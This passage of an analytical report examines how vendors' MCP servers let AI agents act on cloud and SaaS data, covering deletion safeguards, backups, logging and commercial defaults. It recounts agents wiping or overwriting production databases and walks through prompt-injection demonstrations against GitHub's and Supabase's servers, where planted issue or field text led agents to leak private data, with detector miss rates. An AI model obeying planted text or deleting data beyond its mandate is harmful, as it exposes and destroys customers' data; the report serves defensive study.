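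Delayed deletion suits agents because it doesn't depend on anyone judging a command correctly in advance. The agent can finish its task, and a person has two days to notice a mistake. The vendor has to store the data for those two days, and the delay can inconvenience a customer who has a good reason to destroy data at once, such as a legal request to erase someone's records.

But a 48-hour delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS found out quickly because its product stopped working. If an agent deletes an archive of tax records, nothing breaks, and the company may not miss them until its next audit. The email to administrators is then the main protection, and administrators may ignore it if agents delete things every day. A delay of 30 or 90 days would suit rarely used data better.

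Delayed deletion also doesn't cover every way of losing data. Railway's waiting period applies when someone deletes a volume, but not when someone wipes it and keeps it in place, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*. Delayed deletion doesn't protect against overwriting either. In denseflux, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a customer reports that an agent setting up a new application mistakenly connected it to the production database and overwrote the data. Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't restore data in such cases. The customer had no backups because the cheaper Hobby plan didn't include them.

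### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup covers wiping and overwriting as well as deletion, provided that the agent can't destroy it too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, describes three kinds:

- Volume backups are copies that Railway makes on a schedule. It keeps daily ones for six days and monthly ones for three months. Wiping the volume deletes them all.
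- Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous record of changes for about four weeks. A customer can go back to the minute before a mistake, and Railway restores the data into a new database alongside the old one.
- Exported copies are files that the customer makes and can store anywhere. According to the guide, only offsite copies of this kind survive the deletion of a volume or project.

The guide's instructions for automatic exports weaken that last protection by storing the copies in a bucket in the same Railway project. An agent with an account-wide token might delete that bucket too, and Railway's local MCP server has a `remove_bucket` tool. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer if the credential for it isn't on the developer's laptop.

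Customers should also test whether they can restore a backup. Railway recommends recording how long a trial restore takes and how old the copy is. PocketOS had a usable backup, but it was three months old, so it couldn't help with the bookings for that Saturday.

### Previews of changes

A preview lets a person see the combined result of several actions before any of them happens. In Railway's version, called staged changes, the agent can add a service, change a setting and remove a database, but none of these changes takes effect until somebody deploys them.

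danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, shows the benefit. The customer had asked Railway's own agent why a database had crashed, and then believed that the agent had erased the volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot looked at the screenshots and replied that both changes had the status "Discarded". The agent had only proposed them, so the data was still there.

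Someone still has to read a preview, but they make one decision about a whole set of changes. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people consider such decisions more carefully. However, an agent connected to Railway's MCP server can apply its own staged changes by calling `accept-deploy`. Unless the client requires confirmation for that call, nobody has to look at the preview.

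A vendor can also remove the dangerous command. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, dropped its reset command in version 8, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). Developers lose a convenient way to clear a test database, but the protection works whether or not anyone reads confirmation prompts.

Some actions can't be undone. A company can't take back an email its agent has sent to a customer. If a password enters the model's context, the company can replace it but can't be sure where the old one went. Azure therefore has good reason to ask before returning secrets, even though its prompts are as easy to approve without reading as other vendors' prompts.

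## Hostile text in customer data and flaws in the servers

An agent can leak a company's data through an official integration even when the integration has no bugs. This can happen when the agent reads text that outsiders can write, has access to private data, and can put data where outsiders can see it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

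The small company in the running example meets all three conditions if its website accepts uploads. An attacker could upload a file with instructions for the agent to copy the customer list into a public bucket, and the developer's permissions might well allow it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that an attacker using prompt injection can get an agent to do anything it could do for its user.

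Removing any one of the conditions prevents the leak. The settings that vendors offer remove different ones.

| Setting | Condition it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on who wrote the text | Outsiders' text | Text from a trusted person's hijacked account |
| A project limit or a narrower credential | Access to private data outside the limit | Private data inside the limit |
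| Read-only mode | Sending data out by writing to that service | Links that the client loads automatically |
| A tool list with no tool for sending | Sending data out through that server | Drafts or shared files that outsiders can open |

Each setting covers only its own server, so another connected server can still bring in hostile text or let data out. Confirmation prompts and content screening can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but they don't remove any of the conditions that make it possible.

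### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers at the security company attacked a test account through GitHub's official server in May 2025. The account had a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers planted instructions in an issue there. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The published details included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

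The agent could access the private repositories as well as the public one. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so a user who read the prompts could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server meets all three conditions on its own.

Invariant Labs wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone with a patch. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells software that can enforce the limit it recommended, one repository per agent session. The conclusion is right about attacks that involve several services, since GitHub can't see what an agent has read elsewhere. But in this attack, the planted issue, the private data and the pull request all passed through GitHub's server, so GitHub could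 have done more about it than most vendors could.

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora found no official reply from GitHub, but GitHub added several protections over the following months. In August, GitHub (2025) began blocking tool calls that contain secrets, such as access keys, in public repositories. The block is on by default and, according to GitHub's documentation, now also covers private repositories whose owners pay for Advanced Security. It wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because a salary isn't a secret in this sense. GitHub acknowledged in August that other kinds of data could still leak.

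In December, GitHub (2025) announced two more protections. By default, the server now removes text that people can't see, such as invisible characters and hidden HTML, from issues and pull requests. This makes it harder to hide instructions from a repository's maintainers, but it would not have removed the instructions planted in the demonstration, which were in ordinary visible English.

The other addition, lockdown mode, addresses the attack more directly. When users turn it on, it withholds issues and comments in public repositories if their authors don't have permission to push changes there. The tools that GitHub listed as affected include the one for reading a single issue, but not the ones for listing or searching issues, and the agent in the demonstration went through a list. GitHub may have extended the mode since, so anyone relying on it should test reading, listing and searching.

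### The Supabase demonstration

A few weeks later, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on Supabase. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the test used the MCP server's default settings, with Cursor as the client. The database had row-level security, rules that limit which rows each user can see. General Analysis put instructions in a field that customers could fill in. When a developer's agent read that field, it fetched private data and wrote it where the attacker could read it.

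Row-level security rules didn't prevent the leak because the agent used `service_role`, a database role exempt from them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, noted that read-only mode would have stopped the agent from sending the data out, since it did so by writing to the database. The default setting allowed writing.

Supabase replied in September that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which is technically correct, but row-level security doesn't protect a customer whose agent has an exempt role. Supabase largely agreed with its critics about the broader risk. It wrote that many of its users build directly on their production databases and have no security team to stop them. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data.

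Supabase's server was local at the time, and the company now offers a hosted one. Its current instructions for the hosted server recommend read-only mode and a limit to one project. But a customer's starting settings depend on where they copy the server's address. The plain address in the sample configuration still allows writing and gives access to every project in the organization, while the addresses in the company's dashboard and documentation come with both restrictions filled in. Supabase turns off its file storage tools by default, but says it does this to keep the tool list short.

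### Defenses that customers have to turn on

| Defense | What it does | Before the customer changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's hidden-text removal | Strips text that people can't see | On |
| GitHub's secret blocking | Blocks calls containing keys or passwords | On for public repositories |
| GitHub's lockdown mode | Withholds text from outside contributors | Off |
| GitHub's trust labels | Mark results as trusted or untrusted, public or private | Off |
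| Google's Model Armor | Screens tool calls and results | Off |
| Supabase's warnings | Tell the model not to follow instructions in query results | On |

The defenses that are on by default rarely interfere with ordinary work. But Lockdown mode and Model Armor can withhold text that an agent needs, which is a good reason to let customers choose whether to use them. For example, a maintainer who wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public can't use a mode that hides most of them.

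Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether screening is optional. Its security guide for the Workspace servers says developers "must screen" prompts and responses for malicious content, with either Model Armor or a solution of their own. The same page lists Model Armor under the heading "Optional security and safety configurations". The Google Cloud guide to the Cloud SQL server also calls this protection optional. For Spanner, another Google database, Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* makes the customer responsible for enabling it.

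A customer who follows Google Cloud's example for screening MCP traffic may still have no protection against prompt injection. An administrator enables the Model Armor API and then creates a floor setting, which is a minimum set of filters for a project. Google Cloud's sample command turns on filters for malicious web addresses and dangerous content, but not the filter for prompt injection, which Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* treats as a separate choice. The guide then suggests testing the setup by sending a phishing address. This test would succeed even with the injection filter off, so the administrator could easily conclude that everything was working.

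Model Armor also doesn't screen some MCP traffic, including tool lists and resources (files or records that a server offers directly). It doesn't screen calls to unsupported servers either, according to a newer Google Cloud version of the guide, so administrators should check Google's list of supported products for each server they use.

Without any setup, Supabase's server wraps the results of each query in a warning that discourages the model from following any instructions inside. MongoDB's server did much the same in late 2025. Supabase tested its warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and also experimented with using a model to detect dangerous content. It reported that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and its *Model context protocol (MCP)* guide describes the warnings as "not foolproof".

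### How often attacks succeed

Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* also advises customers to mark data, by putting a database record between tags and telling the model never to treat the contents as an instruction. But in tests reported in *PromptArmor* (2025), attacks still succeeded 51.51% of the time when the agent's only defense was to mark data with delimiters. The exact wording affects the result, so this figure doesn't measure Google's or Supabase's version, but it suggests that marking data is a weak defense on its own.

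*PromptArmor* also tested its own method, in which a second model looks for planted instructions and removes them before the agent sees the data. The results depended heavily on the choice of second model. The table compares two versions of the method with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model used as a detector. The last column is calculated from the miss rates.

| Detector | Injections missed | Clean data wrongly flagged | Chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past |
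|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 1.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.74% | 11.24% | 82% |
| DeBERTa | 22.03% | 28.41% | 92% |

The calculation matters because an attacker can usually try more than once. Someone who can open one issue can open ten. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting past the detector, then:

*chance that at least one gets past = 1 − (1 − miss rate)^number of attempts*

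For DeBERTa, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.2203)^10, or about 92%. Getting past the detector doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. But attackers who learn from their failures would have a better chance of getting past it than this, because the formula uses the same success rate for all ten attempts.

False alarms help explain why a vendor might leave screening off. If an agent reads 1,000 clean results in a day, DeBERTa would wrongly flag about 284 of them and PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 about six. Most customers could tolerate six, but PromptArmor calls a large model for each result, which takes time and costs money.

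*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) directly measured how repeated attempts affect a model. It gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, summarizing tasks with a harmless tool call planted in the text. An attacker who kept resending the same prompt had an estimated 93.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (uncertainty range 82.2% to 98.9%). The models in Claude Code and ChatGPT are far more capable, so their rates could be very different. But if a model sometimes obeys planted text, more attempts make it more likely to do so at least once.

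None of these figures measures Model Armor, and Google's guides to setting it up for MCP give no detection rates. A customer can estimate Model Armor's detection rate by testing it on known attacks along with a sample of its own ordinary data.

### Rules that don't depend on spotting an attack

Another approach, which Microsoft calls information-flow control, tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Every piece of data gets one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may see it. The labels stay with the data as the agent works, and a separate program checks them before each tool call. The model's judgment doesn't affect this check, so a persuasive note in a file can't change the result.

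Microsoft explains how this would have stopped the GitHub attack. The server labels the public issue as untrusted and the contents of the private repository as private. Once the agent has read both, the rule prevents it from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

Labels can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer unread email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the numbers yet, has written to ask about them. Alex and Priya may read the preview, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's message. A reply based on both can go only to people who may read both:

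*{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}*

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex.

GitHub's server adds such labels only if the customer requests them with an extra line in the configuration. The labels have no effect unless a separate service enforces the rules, according to the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026). GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has experimental support for enforcing them, but this requires a second setting and covers only some of the GitHub server's tools. For now, other clients may ignore the labels.

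GitHub also has a system for automated agents, Agentic Workflows, which can filter text by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels ranging from text from anonymous newcomers to code a maintainer has merged. A team could let its bug-sorting agent read reports from regular contributors while its code-writing agent sees only merged code. The filtering is more flexible than lockdown mode, but it can't yet stop an agent from copying private data from one repository to another.

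A customer can also limit what the agent can look up. Google Cloud gives the example of a shop's chat agent that answers questions about orders. If the agent has a general tool such as `execute_sql`, a malicious shopper can trick it into showing other people's orders, and telling the agent not to do so usually isn't enough. Google recommends a custom tool that looks up only the current shopper's orders. The application sets the shopper's identity, so the agent can't request anyone else's orders.

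### Bugs in the servers

Official servers also have ordinary software bugs, and some of these disable the protections that customers rely on. AWS published several bulletins about its local servers in 2026:

- In March, AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) reported a way around the setting that limits which files on the user's computer the AWS API server can touch.
- In July, AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) reported that the same server could ignore a customer's security policy. The policy is an optional list of AWS operations to block or restrict. If the server failed to load the necessary data when it started, it kept running without checking the policy at all.
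- In August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) reported that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the server for Amazon MQ, a messaging service, send its login credentials to an address the attacker controlled.
- In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reported that comments inside a database command could get it past the read-only check in the server for MySQL databases.

In the August bug, planted text could influence where the agent tried to connect, and the server didn't restrict the destination. The server's developers could fix that flaw without making the model better at recognizing attacks.

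The July and September bugs matter less to customers who followed the advice to set limits in permissions first. IAM still checked every call in the July case. In the September bulletin, AWS called the MySQL server's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and said the database user's permissions set the real limit. A customer who turned on read-only mode but connected with an administrator's account had much less protection than the setting's name implied.

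GitHub's lockdown mode has had bugs. Aikido, a security company, reported that versions before 1.0.3 had faulty permission checks that could let outsiders' text through. A later bug, *CVE-2026-48529* (GitLab's entry is dated 25 June 2026), affected servers shared by several users. According to Docker's entry, such a server used the first user's credentials to check permissions for everyone who connected afterward, so it could wrongly decide that an outsider's text was safe to show. If the first user's credentials expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server.

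How a protection behaves when it can't do its job affects whether users notice the problem. AWS's server kept running without its policy, which is convenient but leaves the user thinking the policy still applies. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) found that GitHub's server did the opposite. It refused to show an issue because the tester's credentials didn't let it look up the author's permissions. It also refused to show one whose author probably had push access. This makes lockdown mode a poor fit for reading other people's projects, but the user can at least see that something is wrong.

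### Who has to install the fix

Asana, which makes project management software, launched a hosted MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June, it discovered a bug that could show one customer's data to users at another company. Asana took the server offline and brought it back on 17 June. It estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. The bug did not involve prompt injection, and customers who connected an agent could not have prevented the exposure by choosing better settings.

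Because Asana ran the server, it could fix the bug for everyone at once, but a single mistake also put many companies at risk. A local server normally runs separately for each user, so it can't mix up two customers' data this way, although users remain vulnerable to its other bugs until they update it.

| | Hosted server | Local server |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs the fix | The vendor | Each user or their company |
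| How quickly it takes effect | For all customers once the vendor deploys it | When each user updates and restarts |
| Who can shut the server down | The vendor, for everyone | Each user |
| How a customer can confirm the fix | By relying on the vendor's notice | By checking the installed version |

Setup lines that fetch the latest version handle many updates to local servers, but a running server keeps its old code until someone restarts it. Companies that fix the software version to avoid unexpected changes also have to move to the new version themselves. For the July bug, an advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, also recommended a temporary workaround for servers that had started during a connection problem, which was to restart them once the connection was working so that they could load the policy data.

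The vendor's admin pages don't list local servers, so a company that allows them needs to keep its own inventory of who runs which version and have someone read the vendor's security bulletins.

Counting security bulletins is a poor way to compare local servers with hosted ones. Outside researchers can read the code of an open-source local server, and the vendor has to announce a serious flaw because users must install the fix. Customers don't have to do anything when a vendor fixes a hosted server, so they may never hear about a bug that the vendor found and fixed before anyone exploited it.

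## What the setup instructions say and what the logs record

Most developers copy the vendor's setup example, so its settings become the default for most users. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all publish sound advice on limiting agents, but much of it is in security guides, and the vendors' setup examples mostly don't follow it. If an agent deletes the wrong bucket, the default logs record only part of what happened.

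### The examples people copy

In AWS's *Getting started*, the quickest route for Claude Code users is a plugin that includes the server's configuration. The plugin can search documentation without credentials, but to work on the developer's account it uses the AWS credentials stored on their machine. AWS suggests three requests to try, one of which creates a storage bucket. The page doesn't mention giving the agent a narrower role. It does recommend adding a rules file, which contains instructions for working with AWS. The file may improve the agent's work, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do.

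In a longer AWS setup guide, the developer signs in with `aws login`, which keeps renewing the credentials for up to 12 hours, so an agent could keep working in the account for that long after a single sign-in. The guide's last paragraph links to advice on restricting agents with IAM, but it comes after a table of error messages, and a developer whose connection works the first time has little reason to read that far.

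The configuration in the AWS post on access patterns is almost the same as the quick start's, but it adds `--profile agent-dev-role`, which makes the agent use its own role. AWS warns there that developers often give agents their administrator credentials, and the quick start does nothing to prevent this. AWS has a practical reason for leaving the line out, because the role doesn't exist until somebody creates it and a new user's connection would fail. But AWS also offers a setup wizard, `aws configure agent-toolkit`, that connects several agents with one command, and adding a step that creates a read-only role would solve the problem.

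Microsoft tells developers to start the Azure server with `npx -y @azure/mcp@latest server start`. The server can use the account the developer signed in to with `az login`, and the command doesn't turn on read-only mode. One of Microsoft's sample requests asks the agent to create a storage container and upload a Key Vault secret to it. This would copy a password or key out of the service meant to protect it, possibly to a place where more people can read it. The server's confirmation prompt for secrets might stop a careful user, but Microsoft shouldn't suggest the request at all.

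Microsoft's *Azure.Mcp 2.0.2*, the server's download page for .NET developers, has a long list of "cool prompts", including ones to force-delete a virtual machine and turn off protection against denial-of-service attacks. Much further down, Microsoft warns that "autonomous or misconfigured clients may perform destructive actions" and recommends giving the agent as few permissions as possible.

Google Cloud accepts either the user's own credentials or a separate identity. Its Cloud SQL examples use the address that provides every tool.

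In late 2025, Supabase and GitHub both put their advice first. Supabase's instructions began by telling users to read its security advice, and GitHub's told users creating a token to choose which permissions they were comfortable giving an AI tool. Developers are more likely to see a warning placed first, but many will still skip it. Supabase's dashboard does better because the address it provides is already restricted.

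| Example | Whose credentials | Can the agent write, if permissions allow? | Version | Where the security advice is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS quick start | The developer's, from the laptop | Yes | Latest proxy in the Kiro example | None about permissions |
| AWS setup guide | The developer's, through `aws login` | Yes | Proxy fixed at 1.6.2 | A link after the example |
| AWS API server (local) | The default profile on the laptop | Yes | Latest | After the example |
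| Azure download page | The developer's, through `az login` | Yes | One example fixed at 2.0.2, one without a version | After the example |
| Google Cloud SQL | The user's or a separate identity | Yes | Hosted, so nothing to fix | Under "Optional" |
| Supabase (hosted) | The user's account | Yes with the plain address, no with the dashboard's | Hosted, so nothing to fix | Before the example (late 2025) |
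| GitHub (local, late 2025) | A token the user creates | Yes | No version given | Before the example |

A setup example that installs the latest version will run any faulty or compromised release with the developer's credentials, but an example with a fixed version goes out of date. AWS corrected the version number in its launch post a month after publication, and four days later added advice to check for newer versions. For AWS's hosted server, fixing the version affects only the proxy on the developer's laptop, not the server's tools.

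### Who is responsible for limiting the agent

AWS is responsible for maintaining the infrastructure, updating the software and labeling agents' calls on the servers it hosts. Customers are responsible for IAM policies and credentials. Those who run a server themselves also have to update it and check its third-party dependencies.

AWS tells customers in its user guide that "you maintain full control over what your agent can access and do". A company as a whole has this control, but the person reading the sentence often doesn't. A developer following the quick start may not have permission to change IAM policies, and the administrator who does may not know anybody has connected an agent. AWS addresses both as "you", so each can reasonably assume the other will set the limits.

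AWS calls IAM permissions "the primary security control" for the local API server. It also tells customers not to connect the server to sources of untrusted data, such as logs containing text from users. This is hard to follow in practice, because a developer might well want an agent to read those logs to find out why a website is failing. When an agent has to work with such data, AWS recommends a client in which a person checks each command.

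Microsoft provides the Azure server "as is" and accepts no liability for damage from "use, misuse, or misconfiguration", as is common for open-source software. It also tells customers to put safeguards in place "before deployment", but a developer trying out the server on a laptop may not consider that deployment. Microsoft correctly notes that clients differ in which safeguards they support, which is a good argument for putting more safeguards in the server, where Microsoft can control them.

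Google Cloud leaves customers to turn on screening for hostile text, as its Spanner guide showed. All three vendors therefore expect customers to take a further step after connecting an agent, but their examples work just as well without it.

### What AWS records

When an agent deletes a bucket through AWS's hosted MCP server, the relevant CloudTrail entries are those for the tool call that reached the server and for the command the server then sent to S3.

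CloudTrail also separates management events, such as deleting a bucket, from data events, such as reading or deleting a file inside it. Customers can look up the last 90 days of management events without any setup. Data events are off by default and cost extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. When AWS launched the server, it wrote that CloudTrail captures all API calls "for a complete record", but the record can be complete only for customers who have turned on data events.

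AWS's documentation leaves some doubt about whether the default log would show the agent deleting the bucket. In the access-patterns post, AWS writes that calls made through its MCP servers count as data events, which CloudTrail does not record by default. Taken literally, this means the default log would include a bucket deletion if the developer did it by hand, but not if an agent did it through one of those servers. AWS may have generalized too far, because the example in the post is an agent reading a file, which is a data event whoever does it.

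AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail* supports that reading. It covers the MCP server for a data analysis platform, and its sample log entry for a job the server submitted is a management event. CloudTrail therefore probably records the bucket deletion by default. An administrator can check by having an agent delete an empty test bucket and looking for the entry.

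It is even less certain that a tool call will be logged. AWS says the AWS MCP Server's activity appears in Event history, which holds only management events, but it labels its sample entry for a tool call "Data". Customers have to select each resource type for which they want to log data events, and AWS doesn't list the server among those types.

It is also unclear whether the entry keeps the agent's command. In AWS's sample, the entry contains an exact copy of the request, which for `call_aws` would include the command. But in its sample for the SageMaker server, AWS replaces the request's arguments and the results with asterisks. In *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent*, Morita (2025) found a real entry from the preview in which AWS had hidden the details "due to security reasons". That entry was for the initial connection, so AWS may have treated tool calls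 differently. Hiding commands is a reasonable precaution, because they can contain passwords and many employees may be able to read the logs.

The omission would matter most for `run_script`. The program might show that the agent chose `reports-2019` because nobody had changed the files for two years. If CloudTrail doesn't keep the program, AWS probably can't supply it later, since AWS says the server has no permanent storage for customer content and keeps temporary files for at most eight hours.

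### Telling the agent from the developer

When an agent uses the hosted server, the log entry for the S3 command includes the developer's role and has `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` in the `invokedBy` field. In AWS's sample entry, the server's name also replaces the caller's network address, so the entry shows that the command came through the server but not which laptop it came from. An AWS workshop has participants search a different field, `additionalEventData`, for the MCP marker, so a thorough search should cover both fields.

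Log entries for commands run in a terminal are unmarked, so an unmarked entry could come from a person or an agent. Giving the agent a separate role solves this as long as the agent uses only that role, because the role's name appears in the entry however the call is made.

Browser sign-in gives the investigator more information. The log entry for the approval, a management event, also includes the network address. Later calls carry the same sign-in session identifier, which links them to the approval. But the client identifier in AWS's sample is a generated string, so it might not show whether the developer was using Claude Code or Cursor. AWS also lets root users, who have almost unlimited power over an account, connect an agent this way, so an approval by a root user deserves an immediate alert.

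Investigators also have to check the logs in the right AWS region. Morita set the agent to work in the Oregon region but found the log entry in Virginia, where the MCP server was.

The local API server keeps its own log of the commands it runs, in a file on the developer's machine. AWS explains how to copy this log to CloudWatch, but the customer has to set that up. Without a copy, an agent with access to that machine's files could change or delete the record of its own actions.

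### Google Cloud and Azure

Details of both vendors' logs in this part are as of late 2025 unless another date is given. Google Cloud always records changes to resources, such as the deletion of a bucket, in its Admin Activity logs, which it keeps for 400 days. Its Data Access logs, which cover reading and deleting files, are off by default for most services.

BigQuery is an exception, because its Data Access logs are always on and include the text of queries. If an agent deletes a table with `execute_sql`, an investigator can read the exact statement. The audit entries for `run_gcloud_command` leave out the command, so if the agent uses it to delete a bucket, the investigator has to match the tool call's entry with the storage service's entry by caller and time. This is less reliable if the developer was also deleting buckets by hand at the time. Giving the agent a separate identity would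 distinguish its deletions from the developer's.

Azure's counterpart to CloudTrail's management events is the Activity Log, which records the creation, modification and deletion of resources without any setup and keeps entries for 90 days. Operations on the data inside a resource go into resource logs, which the customer has to turn on. If an agent carried out Microsoft's sample request to copy a secret into storage, Azure would record neither the read nor the upload by default, because both are data operations.

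By default, the Azure server also sends telemetry (data about how people use the software) to Microsoft. The customer's own monitoring service receives a copy only if the customer adds a connection string. Microsoft doesn't say whether this telemetry would help an investigation, but a customer who wants to find out has to set up the connection before anything goes wrong.

The local server can use the developer's own sign-in, so Azure's logs may show the same caller name for the agent and the developer. Storage resource logs also include the name that the calling program gives itself. This could help identify the MCP server, but a program can give any name.

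| | Recorded without setup | Needs setup | Can an investigator tell agent from developer? | Does the log keep the command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Browser sign-ins and probably bucket deletions | Reading and deleting files | Yes through the hosted server, no through a terminal | Unclear |
| Google Cloud | Bucket deletions and BigQuery queries | Reading and deleting files in storage | Often, by matching entries or using a separate identity | No for `run_gcloud_command`, yes for BigQuery queries |
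| Azure | Deletion of resources such as storage accounts | Reading secrets, reading and deleting files | Not reliably if both use the same sign-in | The operation, but not the agent's request |

### Reconstructing the deleted bucket

Suppose that on Monday the developer asks Claude Code to delete the buckets nobody uses. The agent connects to AWS through browser sign-in and deletes `reports-2019`, which holds 48,000 files. On Thursday, an accountant reports that the tax records are missing.

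With AWS's default logs, an investigator could probably tell when the bucket was deleted, whose permissions the agent used, and that the command came through the MCP server. The sign-in entry would also show the network address and the client's identifier. But the investigator couldn't list the lost files, because the log would have no entries for them.

Turning on data events beforehand would have filled that gap cheaply. AWS charged $0.10 per 100,000 data events in late 2025, so recording every deletion would have cost about five cents:

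*48,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 ≈ $0.05*

Recording every read can cost much more. A website that serves 500 million files a month from S3 would pay $500 a month to log those reads. AWS customers can save money by logging only writes, or only certain buckets.

But logging only writes can hide an attack. Suppose a visitor had uploaded a note claiming that `reports-2019` was obsolete, and the agent had read it just before the deletion. CloudTrail would have no record of the read, so the investigator might blame the deletion on the agent's misjudgment. A sensible compromise is to log writes everywhere and reads only in buckets that accept files from outsiders. Even then, a read followed by a deletion would only suggest that the note influenced the agent.

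On Google Cloud, the default logs would show who deleted the bucket and when. If the project also had a log entry for the tool call, the investigator could identify the client but not the command the agent submitted. The files' names would be missing here too.

On Azure, whether the default logs recorded a deletion would depend on how the agent did it. Microsoft's sample requests for storage include no deletions, but the server has a tool that writes commands for Azure's command-line program, and a coding agent could run those in a terminal. The Activity Log would record the deletion of a whole storage account under the developer's name, but the default logs would not record a deletion made with `az storage container delete`, which removes one container and its files.

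None of these logs includes the developer's original request, the model's reasoning or whether anyone approved the command. The investigator must look for those in the client's own record. In late 2025, Claude Code kept conversation transcripts on the user's machine and deleted them after 30 days by default. Thirty days would be long enough for the accountant who noticed on Thursday, but not for a company that discovers the loss at its next annual audit. By then, the 90 days of default records at AWS and Azure would also have expired.

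AWS customers can keep CloudTrail entries longer by saving them to a bucket. But people rarely open a log bucket, so an agent looking for buckets "nobody uses" might well choose that one. Saving the logs to a separate AWS account that neither the developer nor the agent can change would protect them from this request.

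## Price, terms and the commercial reasons behind the defaults

How a vendor earns its money affects how freely it gives agents access. AWS earns more when an agent starts another server, while Google earns the same Workspace subscription however many emails an agent reads. From February 2027, Google will require agents to reach Workspace through its own tools. Google presents this mainly as protection for customers, but critics see it as a way to charge for access and favor Gemini, Google's own assistant.

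### Five incentives and the defaults they favor

AWS charges nothing for its MCP server because it makes money from the resources agents use. If an agent starts a virtual machine that costs $0.10 an hour and leaves it running, the customer's bill goes up by about $73 a month. AWS therefore has a reason to give the server away, make it easy to connect and let agents create resources from the start, and it does all three. The incentive explains deletions less well. S3 storage cost about $0.023 per gigabyte a month in late 2025, so an agent that deletes 500 gigabytes of unused files reduces AWS's revenue by $11.50 a month. A vendor that cared only about revenue would make creating easy and deleting hard, but `call_aws` makes both equally easy. Google's Cloud SQL server, which can create a database instance but not delete one, fits the theory better. However, deleting an instance also destroys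 the customer's data, so caution would explain the missing tool just as well.

A vendor that wants to keep its customers has reason to support whatever client they already use and to give agents generous access for everyday work, which usually includes write access. It also has reason to limit bulk export tightly, because an agent that can read every record in a project tracker can also move the whole company to a competitor's tracker over a weekend.

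Google, Microsoft and Salesforce sell AI assistants that work with the data their customers store. Each could make its own assistant more attractive by giving outside agents fewer tools, lower limits or a shorter memory.

To charge for access, a vendor needs one official route where it can count requests, a ban on other routes, and a way to tell agents from ordinary software. It would also want a free allowance, so that developers build their products before they have to pay.

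A vendor can avoid blame for accidents either by preventing them or by making them the customer's responsibility. Optional safeguards make it easy to shift responsibility, because the vendor can point to a setting that the customer never turned on. This could explain why the setup guides of AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud combine good security advice with examples that don't follow it. But a vendor that only wanted to make setup quick would write the same guides, so they are weak evidence of motive. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway could have pointed to its written warning that API deletions were permanent. It changed the default instead, probably because the accident had become so public that defending the old default would have hurt the company more than changing it.

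### What Google changed in Workspace

Google was more open earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* describes a Google command-line tool, `gws`, that any MCP client could use to work with Workspace data. On 1 May, Google opened its hosted servers as a preview and announced usage tiers for them and for the existing Workspace APIs. It cited API abuse and unintended large-scale data transfers as its reasons, but gave no figures on how often agents had caused either. It expected less than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier.

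In its guide to the tiers that month, Google was already telling developers that they would be able to pay for usage above the standard daily limit, and it promised them 90 days' notice. The new limits for Gmail, Calendar and Drive applied to new projects first, and existing projects kept their old limits for at least 60 days.

The full set of rules came in November.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2026 | Google makes the MCP servers and a command-line tool, `gwscli`, generally available, with two usage tiers and new terms |
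| 1 February 2027 | AI agents must use Google's servers or command-line tool |
| 1 April 2027 | Google starts billing developers on the paid tier |

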